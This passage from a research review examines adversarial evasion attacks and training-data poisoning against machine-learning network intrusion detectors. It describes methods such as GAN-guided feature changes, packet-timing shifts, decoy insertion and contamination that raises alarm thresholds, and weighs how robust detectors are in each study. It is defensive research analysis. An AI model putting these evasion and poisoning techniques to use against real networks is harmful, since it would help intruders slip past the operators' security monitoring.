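The researchers also compared NIDSGAN with two earlier generator-based attacks, AdvGAN and IDSGAN, neither of which was designed for the constraints. Without constraints, all three succeeded every time. Once the researchers enforced the constraints, AdvGAN, which came from image recognition, never succeeded, and IDSGAN succeeded 19% of the time. NIDSGAN, which was designed for the constraints, still succeeded 96% of the time with about 60,000 flows for training its substitute model, so the constraints gave the classifier little protection against it.

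But NIDSGAN's constraints are looser than the word "practical" in the paper's title suggests. They check that each numerical feature is within its own range, but not that the values are consistent with each other, so they could allow an average gap between packets that contradicts the duration and packet count. Zolbayar and colleagues altered only features and left converting them into packets to future work. The high success rates are evidence that the classifiers are sensitive to changes in features, but it remains unclear how well the attacks would work on a real network.

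*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker far fewer changes. In the BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT datasets, which cover networks of internet-connected devices, the attacker could edit only a flow's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Features of the victim's replies stayed fixed, and totals and rates had to remain consistent with the edited values.

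The attack needs no gradient. It moves the three editable features towards their average values in benign traffic, trying all seven possible combinations of them. It takes larger steps until a substitute model classifies the flow as benign or ten rounds have passed. The attacker then uses the altered flow against the real detector without having queried it.

Before the adversarial attack, all the detectors had precision and recall above 90%. Afterwards, the average detection rate was between 49% and 64%, depending on the model. Some types of malicious traffic were much easier to hide. Detection of backdoor traffic in ToN-IoT, for example, fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model.

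Debicha and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour model, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, another tree-based method. The results show that supervised detectors can be fragile even when the attacker edits only three basic features, but they do not show how a neural network would have performed, because none was tested.

The attacker also had an advantage that an outsider might lack, because Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in half and gave the attacker one half. The substitute therefore learned from traffic recorded on the same test network as the defender's. The outsider they describe would build a similar network from public information, and that network is unlikely to match the defender's as closely.

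Debicha and colleagues call the changes subtle because the average duration shifted by only about a second or less. An extra second hardly matters in a ten-minute connection, but it would make a five-millisecond scanning probe about 200 times as long. They describe how an attacker could make such changes with real packets, but their algorithm edits flow records, and they do not report sending the modified traffic.

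Debicha and colleagues added a defence that filters traffic before it reaches the detector. It consists of 13 small models, each using one feature, and its better version raised the average detection rates to between 63% and 74%. They trained the models on examples from the same attack. They give no false-alarm rate for the filter, so its effect on ordinary traffic is unclear.

### Attacks that change only the timing

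Changing when packets leave is the simplest way to alter real traffic, since the attacker does not have to touch their contents. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, describe an earlier attack, TANTRA, that relies on timing alone. It trains an LSTM on the delays between benign packets in the target network, then sends the malicious packets with similar delays. In tests with eight attacks against KitNET, another autoencoder and an isolation forest, its average evasion rate was 99.99%. TANTRA needed no access to the detectors. (Han and colleagues' traffic attack also changes timing but adds crafted packets.)

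This result is far more damaging to anomaly detectors than the partial losses that Hashemi and colleagues measured. KitNET may have failed because Kitsune weights recent packets more heavily in every statistic, so changing the delays affects nearly all of its features at once. However, TANTRA's attacker needs a recording of benign traffic from the protected network, which an outsider would struggle to obtain. TANTRA also sets no limit on how far a packet can move from its original time, so an attack that depends on speed could evade detection but no longer do much harm.

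Ennaji and colleagues designed a timing attack on supervised detectors that needs neither benign traffic nor a substitute model. Many detectors compute features over fixed time windows, which were two seconds long in this experiment. Shifting a packet slightly in time can put it in the next window and change both windows' features. The attack never shifts a packet by more than one second or by more than the natural variation in the flow's gaps between packets. However, the attacker has to guess where the windows begin and end.

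One experiment changed packet timestamps, reassigned the packets to windows, and recalculated five features from the altered traffic. For a neural-network classifier on ToN-IoT, the attack hid 40.7% of the ransomware windows that the classifier had detected, but fewer than 1.5% of those containing floods, scans or password guessing. On a newer industrial dataset, it hid 96.3% of the windows labelled as distributed denial of service. That traffic consisted of slow attacks that hold connections open with few packets, so moving a handful of packets could change a window completely.

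The highest success rates call for some caution. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, the classifier has no record of that window to classify, and the experiment can count this as an evasion. But the packets are still in a neighbouring window, where they may set off an alarm. An intruder wants the whole attack to go unnoticed, which is harder than hiding individual windows.

After the attack, a random forest missed 6% of the ransomware windows it had previously detected, while the neural network missed 40.7%, though the neural network was already less accurate. Neither this experiment nor TANTRA's can show which kind of learner is more vulnerable to timing changes, because the attacks, features and measures of success differ.

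### PANDA and the effect of saving packets

In *PANDA*, Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid running a feature extractor backwards by encoding packets as a reversible image and altering only the packets' timing. This solves only part of the problem, because a gradient attack can produce images that no packets would have made. Converting such an image back changes each value to the nearest possible one, which may remove details the attack depends on. Rounding had this effect on the traffic that Bunzel and Siwakoti saved in their July 2026 study.

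Their result comes from a reproduction of PANDA that appears to contain an error in the direction of the attack, so it does not prove that the original has the same weakness. But it shows why measuring the evasion rate on images in memory is not enough. The researcher has to save or send the packets, extract the features again, and measure the score.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors to catch PANDA's alterations. The first, the Residual Localisation Detector, raises an alarm if at least 16% of an autoencoder's reconstruction error lies in the timing columns. It missed 111 of 39,058 altered windows of traffic and raised two false alarms on the same number of clean windows.

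Despite that 99.7% overall detection rate, the detector did badly on one device, a Lenovo smart bulb, where it caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service-detection traffic. The detector missed only 111 altered windows in total, so the bulb's traffic for these two attacks can have made up no more than about 150 windows, too few to lower the overall rate much. A network with many such bulbs would be much less well protected than the overall rate suggests.

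This detector also classified the altered images in memory, before conversion into packets. A detector on a real network would never receive those images, and this detector's performance on traffic an attacker could send remains unknown.

The Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency Detector uses a small autoencoder that learns the timing of clean traffic. In a more realistic test, Bunzel and Siwakoti saved altered traffic as packets, read it back, and ran the detector on it. The detector caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows (98.6%) and raised one false alarm on 1,342 clean windows.

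It is less clear what this detector recognised, because the paper's use of "clean" is ambiguous. The paper defines false alarms in terms of benign windows, but its examples of clean scores include ARP spoofing, which is an attack. If "clean" means benign, the detector may have noticed only the unusual timing of port scans and other attacks, since saving the packets had undone much of the alteration. If the clean windows include the same attacks before alteration, the result is better evidence that some trace of PANDA survives.

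Both detectors rely on the fact that PANDA changes only timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could alter other fields instead and keep the timing close to normal. They assumed that the attacker did not know about the detectors. They did not test an adaptive attacker who optimises the traffic to evade the autoencoder and the added detectors together.

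## Experiments that give different learners the same attack

Most experiments on altered traffic cannot be used to rank supervised and unsupervised detectors, because each study uses its own attack, features and data. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair comparison in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. They altered real packets and tested two unsupervised and four supervised models on the same features and malicious traffic.

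### How the attack finds traffic that passes

In this experiment's main tests, the attacker knows which features the detector computes and has some benign traffic to learn from, but knows nothing about the model. The attacker never sees the detector's scores or alarms in any of the tests.

The attack begins by looking for a target: a list of feature values that is close to the malicious traffic but looks benign. Two neural networks produce it. A generator *G* takes the features *f* of a malicious packet and some random noise *z*, and proposes altered features. A discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a list of features came from the generator and not from benign traffic. The generator minimises the average of:

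log D(G(f, z)) + RMSE(f, G(f, z))

The first term falls as the discriminator classifies the altered features as benign, and the second keeps those features close to the original. The discriminator therefore acts as a substitute for the detector.

The attack then searches for packets whose features come as close as possible to the target. The feature extractor has no gradient to follow, so Han and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps several candidate versions of the traffic and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. The search can change packet timing and insert decoy packets, but it cannot delete or reorder the original packets. When comparing models, they allowed up to half as many decoys as original packets and let the traffic take up to five times as long as the original.

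Aiming for the nearest benign-looking features usually raised the evasion rate against Kitsune by 10% to 20% compared with imitating ordinary benign traffic directly. The increase was more than 90% for fuzzing, in which an attacker sends unexpected inputs to find weaknesses.

### Six models and two sets of features

The unsupervised models were KitNET and an isolation forest. The supervised models were a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected neural network), logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Only KitNET and the perceptron were deep models.

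Han and colleagues tested every model with Kitsune's packet features and again with flow features. The table gives evasion rates for traffic from the Mirai botnet and for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack from CIC-IDS2017. The last two columns are calculated. "Still detected" combines the evasion rate with each model's detection rate before the attack.

| Model | Botnet, packet features | DDoS, packet features | Botnet, flow features | DDoS, flow features | Average evasion | Still detected |
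|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET (unsupervised, deep) | 99.4% | 55.9% | 38.9% | 32.0% | 57% | 41% |
| Isolation forest (unsupervised) | 33.6% | 17.7% | 37.3% | 26.0% | 29% | 64% |
| Multilayer perceptron (supervised, deep) | 45.2% | 50.6% | 38.8% | 50.4% | 46% | 47% |
| Logistic regression (supervised) | 54.7% | 70.6% | 40.7% | 36.8% | 51% | 43% |
| Decision tree (supervised) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 30.8% | 35.6% | 49% | 43% |
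| Support vector machine (supervised) | 40.3% | 79.6% | 84.6% | 40.9% | 61% | 33% |

The unsupervised models had an average evasion rate of 43%, and the supervised ones 52%. That 9-point gap is much smaller than the 28-point gap between KitNET and the isolation forest, which both learn without attack labels. How a model learned was therefore a poor predictor of its robustness in this experiment.

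The two deep models rank in the opposite order, with KitNET's average 10 points worse than the perceptron's. But this ranking depends entirely on the result for botnet traffic with packet features. Without it, KitNET averages 42% and the perceptron 47%. With flow features, the two are almost equal on botnet traffic, and the perceptron does 18 points worse on the DDoS.

KitNET's worst result would still matter a great deal to an operator. Of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet sample, KitNET would catch only about 43 after the attack, assuming it caught 92% before, as its reported detection rate implies. The perceptron would still catch about 4,300, so an operator using it would almost certainly notice the intrusion.

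Han and colleagues conclude from the botnet results that traditional models are more robust than deep ones. Their figures support this for KitNET but not for the perceptron, which had a lower evasion rate than logistic regression or the decision tree when all three used packet features.

### Why the ranking may not carry over

The detectors did not operate at the same false positive rate, so some may have been harder to evade only because their thresholds were lower. For the DDoS attack with packet features, the isolation forest and the perceptron caught similar shares of malicious packets (89% and 91%), but their precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 85% and 98%. On the same mix of traffic, the isolation forest would have raised roughly eight times as many false alarms, so a lower threshold may account for some of its apparent robustness.

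A low threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because with flow features the isolation forest had 100% precision on the DDoS and still had the lowest evasion rate of the six models.

The actual false positive rates are impossible to work out. The DDoS test sample has 9,966 malicious packets and only 34 benign ones. KitNET caught 97% of the malicious packets, so its precision on that sample would be at least 99.6% even if it flagged every benign packet. The reported precision is 94%, so it must come from a different mix of traffic.

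KitNET's grouping of features may also make it unusually easy to manipulate. Han and colleagues found that the 10% of features that their attack exploited most could affect more than half of the groups. If the grouping is to blame, the weakness is specific to KitNET, not general to unsupervised learning. Testing a single large autoencoder on the same traffic would have helped to show whether it is.

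As in the two-feature example earlier, a detector's robustness also depends on how far the attack starts from the boundary and on the changes the attacker can make. KitNET gave the DDoS packets anomaly scores many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The alterations reduced these scores by more than 99.99%, yet KitNET still detected 44% of the packets it had detected before.

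KitNET was vulnerable to timing changes in the botnet traffic. Spreading the packets out at random, with no substitute model, hid 63% of them from KitNET, 5% from the perceptron and 0.2% from the isolation forest. The attack might also favour models that happen to resemble its discriminator, but that is a poor explanation for KitNET's result on this traffic.

One possible reason is that the botnet's scans differed from benign camera traffic mainly in their speed. Slowing them down would then remove most of what KitNET could detect, while a classifier trained on malicious packets could also have learned their sizes or other details. The supervised models were trained on 50,000 malicious packets, apparently from the same types of attack used in the tests. The comparison therefore omits attacks that nobody has labelled, where anomaly detectors should have the greatest advantage.

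An attacker could achieve higher evasion rates than these. Han and colleagues also ran an attack based on Hashemi and colleagues' method, which uses the model's score directly. It did worse than their own attack against every model, with only 0.5% evasion against the isolation forest on botnet packets. An attacker who can see the score should be able to do at least as well as one who cannot, so the weak result probably reflects a poor search method. A better search might change the ranking again.

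### Whether the altered attacks still worked

Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic between virtual machines. The table shows what changed and the evasion rates against Kitsune for attackers who knew all of its features or none of them. Those who knew none used other common traffic features.

| Attack | Evasion, all features known | Evasion, no features known | Effect of the alterations |
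|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 99.4% | 83.5% | Found the same 8 devices in three times as long |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | 82.7% | Sent the same malicious inputs |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | Found the same 3 open ports in four times as long |
| Flood using the SSDP protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% | Lost 39% of its bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | Made the same 60 attempts in four times as long |
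| DDoS | 55.9% | 33.1% | Lost 36% of its bandwidth |

This is much better evidence of a practical threat than an experiment that only edits features. A port scan that takes 27 seconds instead of 7 is just as useful to an intruder. The floods are less convincing, because a flood with a third less bandwidth might not overwhelm its target. Han and colleagues report that the attacks' effects did not change, but they could measure the final effect only for the two scans, because they had too little information about the original victims to reproduce the damage from the other four attacks.

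When the attacker did not know the features, the evasion rate fell by 62 percentage points for the port scan but by only 16 for the botnet scan. Han and colleagues emphasise that the anomaly scores still fell substantially, but traffic that scores above the threshold is still detected.

They also tested three defences, all on Kitsune. The best one simulated the attack and removed the 20% of features that the attack manipulated most easily. This reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score on ordinary traffic by no more than 5%. Removing 20% of the features with a standard selection method helped only in some cases.

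Adversarial training, which retrains a model on altered examples with their correct labels, had a small and unstable effect. This may be because KitNET normally trains only on benign traffic, so there is no obvious way to train it on examples labelled malicious. Han and colleagues instead attribute the result to the attack, which they say can still exploit vulnerable features.

### Flow records with unequal detectors

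A study of flow records by the research organisation CableLabs seems to favour unsupervised detectors. In *Gremlins in the Network*, Haefner and Schwenke (2024) attacked a multilayer perceptron, a random forest, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. They trained the last two only on benign flows. They drew balanced samples of 200,000 flows from NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, a merged collection of 75 million.

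Two of their attacks worked on all four models. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a flow and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that raise the flow's score. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the most successful altered flows. Both attacks use the detector's score, so the attacker needs much more information than in Han and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | Annealing | Genetic algorithm |
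|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (supervised, deep) | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest (supervised) | 100% | 100% |
| One-class support vector machine (unsupervised) | 20% | 100% |
| Isolation forest (unsupervised) | 87% | 40% |

The results were similar when the attacks could not change the IP addresses. The supervised models still failed every time, while the two search methods gave results of 24% and 100% against the one-class machine and 86% and 50% against the isolation forest. Each unsupervised model resisted one method much better than the other, so an experiment with only one method could have ranked either model higher.

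The unsupervised detectors were also nearly unusable before the attack. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 80% of the test flows were malicious, which would mean that the one-class machine raised an alarm on about 90% of the benign flows and the isolation forest on about 50%. An attacker has little chance of passing as benign when a detector flags 90% of benign flows. These figures assume that precision and recall refer to malicious traffic. If they refer to benign traffic, the one-class machine missed about 90% of the attacks and the isolation forest about 50%.

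The altered flows may no longer have been attacks. In one of Haefner and Schwenke's examples, a denial-of-service flow using TCP on port 80 became a flow with a different protocol number on port 2615, which would no longer attack a web server. They acknowledge that keeping the addresses fixed is not enough for a working attack. An unrestricted search can fool all four models at least some of the time, but the results give little evidence about which model would be safest on a real network.

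### Sixteen detectors for a 5G core network

Anomaly detectors varied even more in a study of the 5G core, the part of a mobile network that handles authentication and user sessions. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues tested twelve anomaly detectors, none of which used deep learning, and four ensembles. The malicious traffic abused PFCP, a protocol used to control how the network forwards users' data.

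The attacker could see each detector's score and try up to 100 altered versions of a packet. Two search methods changed only the fields that Manca and colleagues judged an attacker could alter without breaking the protocol or the attack. The table shows the results for one of these methods, a genetic algorithm called differential evolution. Scaling here means adjusting each feature to a typical range before training, using a method that extreme values do not distort.

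| Detector | Evasion without scaling | Evasion with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, Gaussian mixture, COPOD, ECOD | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours, angle-based detector | 100% | 0% |
| Histogram-based detector | 98.4% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 49.0% | 0.2% |
| Feature bagging | 100% | 98.4% |
| Local outlier factor, LODA, INNE | 100% | 100% |
| Ensembles | 98.4% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

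All twelve single detectors learned from the same benign packets, but some never failed and others failed every time. Scaling the features, a routine step before training, made the nearest-neighbour detector go from completely vulnerable to completely robust against this search. An experiment that compares one supervised model with one unsupervised model could therefore find either one more robust, depending on which detectors the researchers chose and how they prepared the data.

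The evasion rates in the table do not show that some of the detectors with perfect scores were inaccurate. ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each feature, caught only 51% of the malicious packets before the attack. Principal component analysis caught 78% but raised false alarms on 31% of the benign packets.

The ensembles come closest to a supervised detector. Each feeds the scores of five anomaly detectors into a support vector classifier. Manca and colleagues state that the data used to train this classifier contained no malicious packets, but they list 1,085 in that part of the dataset. An ordinary two-class classifier also needs examples of both classes, so the ensembles probably learned from attack labels. They were the most accurate detectors on unaltered traffic, with F1 scores of at least 0.97, but the genetic algorithm evaded them at least half the time. In this case, the extra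 labels seem to have improved accuracy without making the detectors robust.

Floods account for 1,026 of the 1,085 malicious test packets, so all of these evasion rates are weak evidence about the other four attacks. Manca and colleagues also did not rebuild the altered features into replayable traffic, so they have not shown that every altered packet would work.

### Nine deep detectors

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) included more deep models than any of these studies. Its attack, PATG, changes the timing, size and protocol of packets. A generator learns to make the packets' features resemble benign traffic and fool a substitute classifier, which trains on labelled benign and malicious samples. The attack was tested on nine detectors, including convolutional and recurrent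 networks and Kitsune's autoencoder, and all nine used Kitsune's packet features.

The evasion rate was above 50% for four of the six attack types in the main tests and reached 99% for fuzzing. Further tests on ToN-IoT gave average evasion rates of 81% for reconnaissance and 69% for ransomware. A combination of a convolutional network and an LSTM was among the most accurate detectors on unaltered traffic but also one of the easiest to evade. Its detection rate for reconnaissance fell from 99% to 12%. Simpler convolutional and recurrent networks were less accurate to begin with but lost a smaller share of their detections.

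Yao and colleagues suggest that the more complex network had overfitted to its training data. Whatever the cause, the results show that architecture can matter a great deal even when the features and the attack stay the same.

This study is hard to use for comparing kinds of learning. The paper describes the detectors as classifiers that separate benign from malicious traffic, but also says they train only on benign traffic. Kitsune's autoencoder fits the second description, but the other networks could have learned either way.

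PATG also changes packets more freely than Han and colleagues' attack, which leaves the original packets' contents alone. In ransomware traffic, for example, PATG can switch packets between TCP and UDP, which would normally break a TCP connection. Yao and colleagues replayed the altered traffic and report that it "basically retains" its malicious function. Their detailed example is a fuzzing attack, which took 22.6 seconds after the changes instead of 24.0.

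Adversarial training worked better for them than for Han and colleagues. On botnet traffic, it reduced evasion by 42% for PATG and 51% for the fast gradient sign method, while selecting the most important 70% of features gave limited and unstable protection. Their default target was the combined convolutional and LSTM network. If they trained it as a classifier, it could learn directly from altered examples labelled malicious, which an ordinary autoencoder cannot do.

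### Results by kind of learner

The table below groups the results from the three studies in which the kind of learner is reasonably clear. For Haefner and Schwenke, it covers the two attacks that worked on every model, with all features open to change. For Manca and colleagues, it covers both search methods, with and without scaling.

| Kind of learner | Han and colleagues (packets) | Haefner and Schwenke (features) | Manca and colleagues (features) |
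|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, deep | 39% to 51% | 100% | – |
| Supervised, not deep | 31% to 85% | 100% | – |
| Unsupervised, deep | 32% to 99% | – | – |
| Unsupervised, not deep | 18% to 37% | 20% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Anomaly scores combined by a classifier | – | – | 49% to 100% |

KitNET is the only deep unsupervised detector in these studies, so they cannot show how autoencoders in general compare with deep classifiers. The isolation forest did well against Han and colleagues' attack, but attacks evaded it up to 87% of the time in Haefner and Schwenke's tests and more than 70% of the time in Kuppa and colleagues' work. None of the three studies includes a semi-supervised detector, although the 2026 comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues does.

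### Whether an attack on one kind of learner works on the other

Han and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that attacks can transfer from a supervised substitute to an unsupervised target. Their discriminator is a classifier because it learns to separate benign features from generated ones. Traffic altered with its help evaded KitNET 32% to 99% of the time and the isolation forest 18% to 37% of the time, although the attack used no feedback from either detector.

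That success may depend on the kind of attack. The generator makes malicious traffic more like benign traffic, which should lower its score on any detector that has learned what benign traffic looks like. A simpler attack on a classifier may instead move the traffic into one of the empty regions Biggio and colleagues describe, where an anomaly detector could still raise an alarm. Attacks that imitate benign traffic should therefore transfer between kinds of learner better than attacks that only cross a classifier's boundary, but none of these experiments compares the two.

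There is less evidence for transfer in the other direction. PANDA's traffic, made with a substitute autoencoder, reportedly also evaded other detectors, but Bunzel and Siwakoti's reproduction adds little support.

Ennaji and colleagues argue that attacks transfer best when the substitute and the target have similar architectures, features and training data. The evidence on architecture is mixed. The perceptron is the model most like Han and colleagues' discriminator, but its average evasion rate was lower than those of the other supervised models and KitNET. In Alatawi's tests, the second neural network was also much more robust than the random forest, though slightly less robust than LightGBM.

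Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, found a similar pattern outside network traffic. They computed attacks on a small neural network and tried them on models that detect anomalies in electric-vehicle charging records. Under one iterated gradient attack, which changed each feature by up to 0.31, a multilayer perceptron lost about 16% of its detections and four tree-based models lost 25% to 27% of theirs. The tree-based models also lost more than the neural networks on sensor readings from a simulated clean room. All of these models are supervised classifiers, although the paper calls them anomaly detection systems.

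Similar features seem to matter more to an attack's success than similar architecture. Attackers who knew none of Kitsune's features were much less successful in Han and colleagues' tests, especially with port scans. Yao and colleagues found that most of the drop in success came between knowing a quarter of the features and knowing none. An attacker who guesses only part of the feature set may therefore get most of the benefit of knowing all of it.

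Similarity between the attacker's training data and the detector's may matter just as much, but these experiments hardly test it. Han and colleagues gave the attacker benign packets that were not in the test traffic but apparently came from the same datasets. An attacker without access to the target network would have to train on traffic from another one. This should hinder attacks on an anomaly detector more than attacks on a classifier that has also learned what common attacks look like on any network.

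## Experiments that contaminate an anomaly detector's training traffic

An attacker who can send traffic while an anomaly detector is still learning may not need to disguise later attacks. The detector trains without labels, so whatever crosses the network during training becomes part of what it treats as normal, and nobody has to change a stored record or label. Attack traffic can enter the training data through an unnoticed intrusion, through misconfigured equipment, or because an adversary sends it on purpose, according to Nkashama, Masakuna Félicien and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*.

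Contamination can lower the scores of attacks, because the model learns to reconstruct them. It can also raise the threshold, so that traffic with higher scores passes. Experiments need to measure these effects separately, because one that sets its threshold on clean data will show only the change in the model.

### A threshold that one packet can raise

Kitsune's basic alarm threshold is φβ, where φ is the highest score in training and β is a sensitivity factor of at least 1. In Mirsky and colleagues' procedure, the detector scores each training packet, raises φ if the score is the highest so far, and then trains on the packet. It therefore scores the first packet of an attack before learning from it.

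Suppose the highest score from clean training traffic is 0.4 and β is 1, so the detector raises an alarm at 0.4. If a single attack packet scores 2.0 during training, the threshold rises fivefold, to 2.0. Later attack packets that score 1.2 then pass, even though one packet in a million hardly changes the model. The operator cannot correct this with β, because β cannot go below 1.

A percentile threshold is much less sensitive to a single packet. If the operator sets it at the 99.9th percentile of a million training scores, about 1,000 packets score above it, and one more high-scoring packet moves the threshold by about one place in the ranking. This protection fails if attack packets fill all of those places. For example, if 5,000 of the million packets were attack packets scoring 2.0, the threshold would be 2.0 again. Another drawback is that about one in a thousand ordinary packets would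 set off an alarm.

Contamination may affect KitNET slightly differently, because KitNET widens a feature's range during training whenever a packet falls outside it. If it does this before scoring the packet, the rescaled values and their reconstructions all lie between 0 and 1, so no training score can exceed 1. The threshold in the example could then rise only two and a half times, but the attack packet would also have stretched the range. If a feature reaches 100 in benign traffic and 1,000 in one attack packet, all the benign values end up in the bottom tenth of the range, and a later value of 900 falls within it.

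### A model that learns to reconstruct attacks

Training an autoencoder minimises the average error over all the training traffic. If a share α of that traffic is malicious, the loss is:

L = (1 − α) · (mean error on benign traffic) + α · (mean error on attacks)

The network can lower this loss by reconstructing attacks better, even if it reconstructs benign traffic slightly worse. In the earlier example with two features, benign flows lay on the segment from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and a linear autoencoder gave the attack at (0.9, 0.3) an error of 0.42. If copies of that attack make up 10% of the training data and the benign flows are spread evenly along the segment, the line that fits the data best tilts towards the attack. The attack's error falls to 0.20, while the errors of benign flows rise from zero to as much as 0.15.

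Contamination can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. The old threshold of 0.1 would still catch this attack, but it would also flag some benign flows. If an operator raised the threshold enough to stop those alarms, a small further increase would let the attack through.

### Six deep detectors on contaminated traffic

Nkashama's group measured the effect of contaminated training data on detectors in two studies. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* covers six detectors and three datasets, with attacks making up 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% of the training data. The 2024 study adds two datasets, a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and a modified autoencoder.

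The six detectors are a plain autoencoder, ALAD, DAGMM, DSEBM, NeuTraLAD and DUAD. DSEBM learns an energy function that should be high for unusual flows. NeuTraLAD learns several ways of transforming a flow, and scores the flow by how well the transformed versions match the original while remaining distinct from each other. DUAD is an autoencoder that repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps only the clusters with low variance, to try to discard attacks.

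The researchers kept the attacks used for contamination separate from those used for testing, and kept the mix of test traffic constant. They repeated each experiment 20 times. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a labelled fifth of the test data, then measured performance on the rest. The table gives average F1 scores from the 2024 study. "Constrained" marks the versions with the researchers' remedy.

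| Detector | KDD Cup 1999, clean → 12% | NSL-KDD, clean → 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean → 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 94.7% → 82.6% | 89.4% → 83.7% | 49.5% → 35.0% |
| DAGMM | 93.8% → 40.7% | 86.0% → 77.7% | 41.7% → 15.9% |
| DSEBM | 96.7% → 92.5% | 93.4% → 78.5% | 32.9% → 31.8% |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7% → 81.7% | 94.4% → 82.1% | 61.7% → 24.8% |
| Autoencoder | 93.8% → 69.9% | 94.2% → 81.3% | 60.2% → 23.4% |
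| DUAD | 96.8% → 91.3% | 92.6% → 78.7% | 57.3% → 43.3% |
| Constrained autoencoder | 94.7% → 93.3% | 92.4% → 91.8% | 63.0% → 42.0% |
| Constrained DUAD | 97.6% → 91.0% | 92.4% → 91.5% | 67.5% → 43.7% |

DAGMM's collapse on KDD Cup 1999 is the largest performance drop in the table, but it is weak evidence about real networks. The 2022 study followed Zenati and colleagues in treating that dataset's attack records as normal, so the "contamination" was benign traffic mixed into training data made up of attacks.

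The results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are more relevant and also bad. With 12% contamination, the plain autoencoder caught 27% of the attacks, down from 60%, and its precision fell from 62% to 21%, so about four in five alarms were false. DSEBM hardly changed, but it caught only 37% of the attacks even after clean training.

Results on the newer datasets were similar. On CIC-IoT23, which comes from a network of 105 smart devices, NeuTraLAD had the best F1 score after training on clean traffic, 85.2%, but its score fell by more than 30% at the highest contamination level. No detector scored above 70% on the Kitsune captures.

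These averages combine many types of attack, and the outcome for a single type can be much worse. In the 2022 study, the researchers contaminated the autoencoder's training data with botnet traffic alone, at 1%. The F1 score fell from 63% to 53%, about as much as with 5% mixed attacks, and the detector missed all the botnet traffic. The mixed attacks slightly improved the detection of infiltration and SQL injection, but more benign flows set off false alarms.

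All these experiments used ordinary attack traffic, with its features unchanged, as the contamination. An adversary who chose the traffic to do the most damage could do at least as much harm with the same amount, so the measured losses are a lower bound on what deliberate poisoning could achieve. The experiments also leave out the effect of contamination on the detection threshold. An operator who trains a detector without labels would not normally have labelled attacks for choosing the best threshold, and setting the threshold from the contaminated training scores could increase the losses.

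However, 12% is a lot of malicious traffic to go unnoticed. A flood could easily reach that share, but a quiet intrusion would not, so the result with 1% of botnet traffic is more useful for judging the practical risk.

### A penalty on the compressed code

The group's remedy restricts how the autoencoder can compress its training data. If *z* is the compressed code of a flow *x*, the new loss is:

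L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z − c‖²

The network learns the centre *c* along with its weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most flows are benign, so *c* should end up among their codes. An attack that needs a very different code then adds to the penalty, which discourages the network from learning to reconstruct it. The anomaly score is still the reconstruction error.

In principle, a network can reduce the penalty without changing any reconstruction by shrinking all its codes towards *c* and enlarging the decoder's weights to compensate. How well the remedy works may therefore depend on other limits on the weights.

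In the experiments, it clearly helped the plain autoencoder, whose F1 score on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at 12% contamination was 42.0% with it and 23.4% without it. It helped DUAD a lot on NSL-KDD but hardly at all on the other two datasets in the table.

The two studies are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 scores for the "autoencoder" on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are the same as the 2024 scores for the constrained version at every contamination level. The 2022 study mentions a penalty on the compressed code, so its autoencoder was probably the constrained one, at least on this dataset. If so, the detector already had the remedy when 1% of botnet traffic made it miss that botnet entirely.

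### Eleven detectors at a water plant

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, also isolated the effect on the model by choosing every threshold on clean labelled data. They used sensor readings with 44 features from a water-treatment testbed instead of network traffic, and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data.

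The most accurate detectors were often the ones that contaminated training data harmed most. An LSTM autoencoder had the best F1 score after clean training, 0.88, but fell to about 0.44 when Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data with 1% randomly chosen attack records. Three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours each lost more than half of their F1 score at the same contamination level. An ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, from 0.87 to 0.57 at 10% contamination.

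An isolation forest, by contrast, lost nothing at any contamination level, though it missed 42% of the attacks even after clean training. Principal component analysis (PCA) lost at most 0.045. A detector that depends on nearby training points can classify an attack differently after a few similar attacks enter the data, whereas one that summarises the whole dataset changes little. This suggests that the type of model matters as much for contamination as it did for evasion, although these results come from a plant's sensor readings, which are more regular than traffic on most networks.

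PCA did well even though *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* calls it extremely sensitive, and earlier experiments on network traffic support that description. One likely reason for the difference is that Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attacks to the training traffic, while the attackers in the earlier experiments chose traffic that would shift the model.

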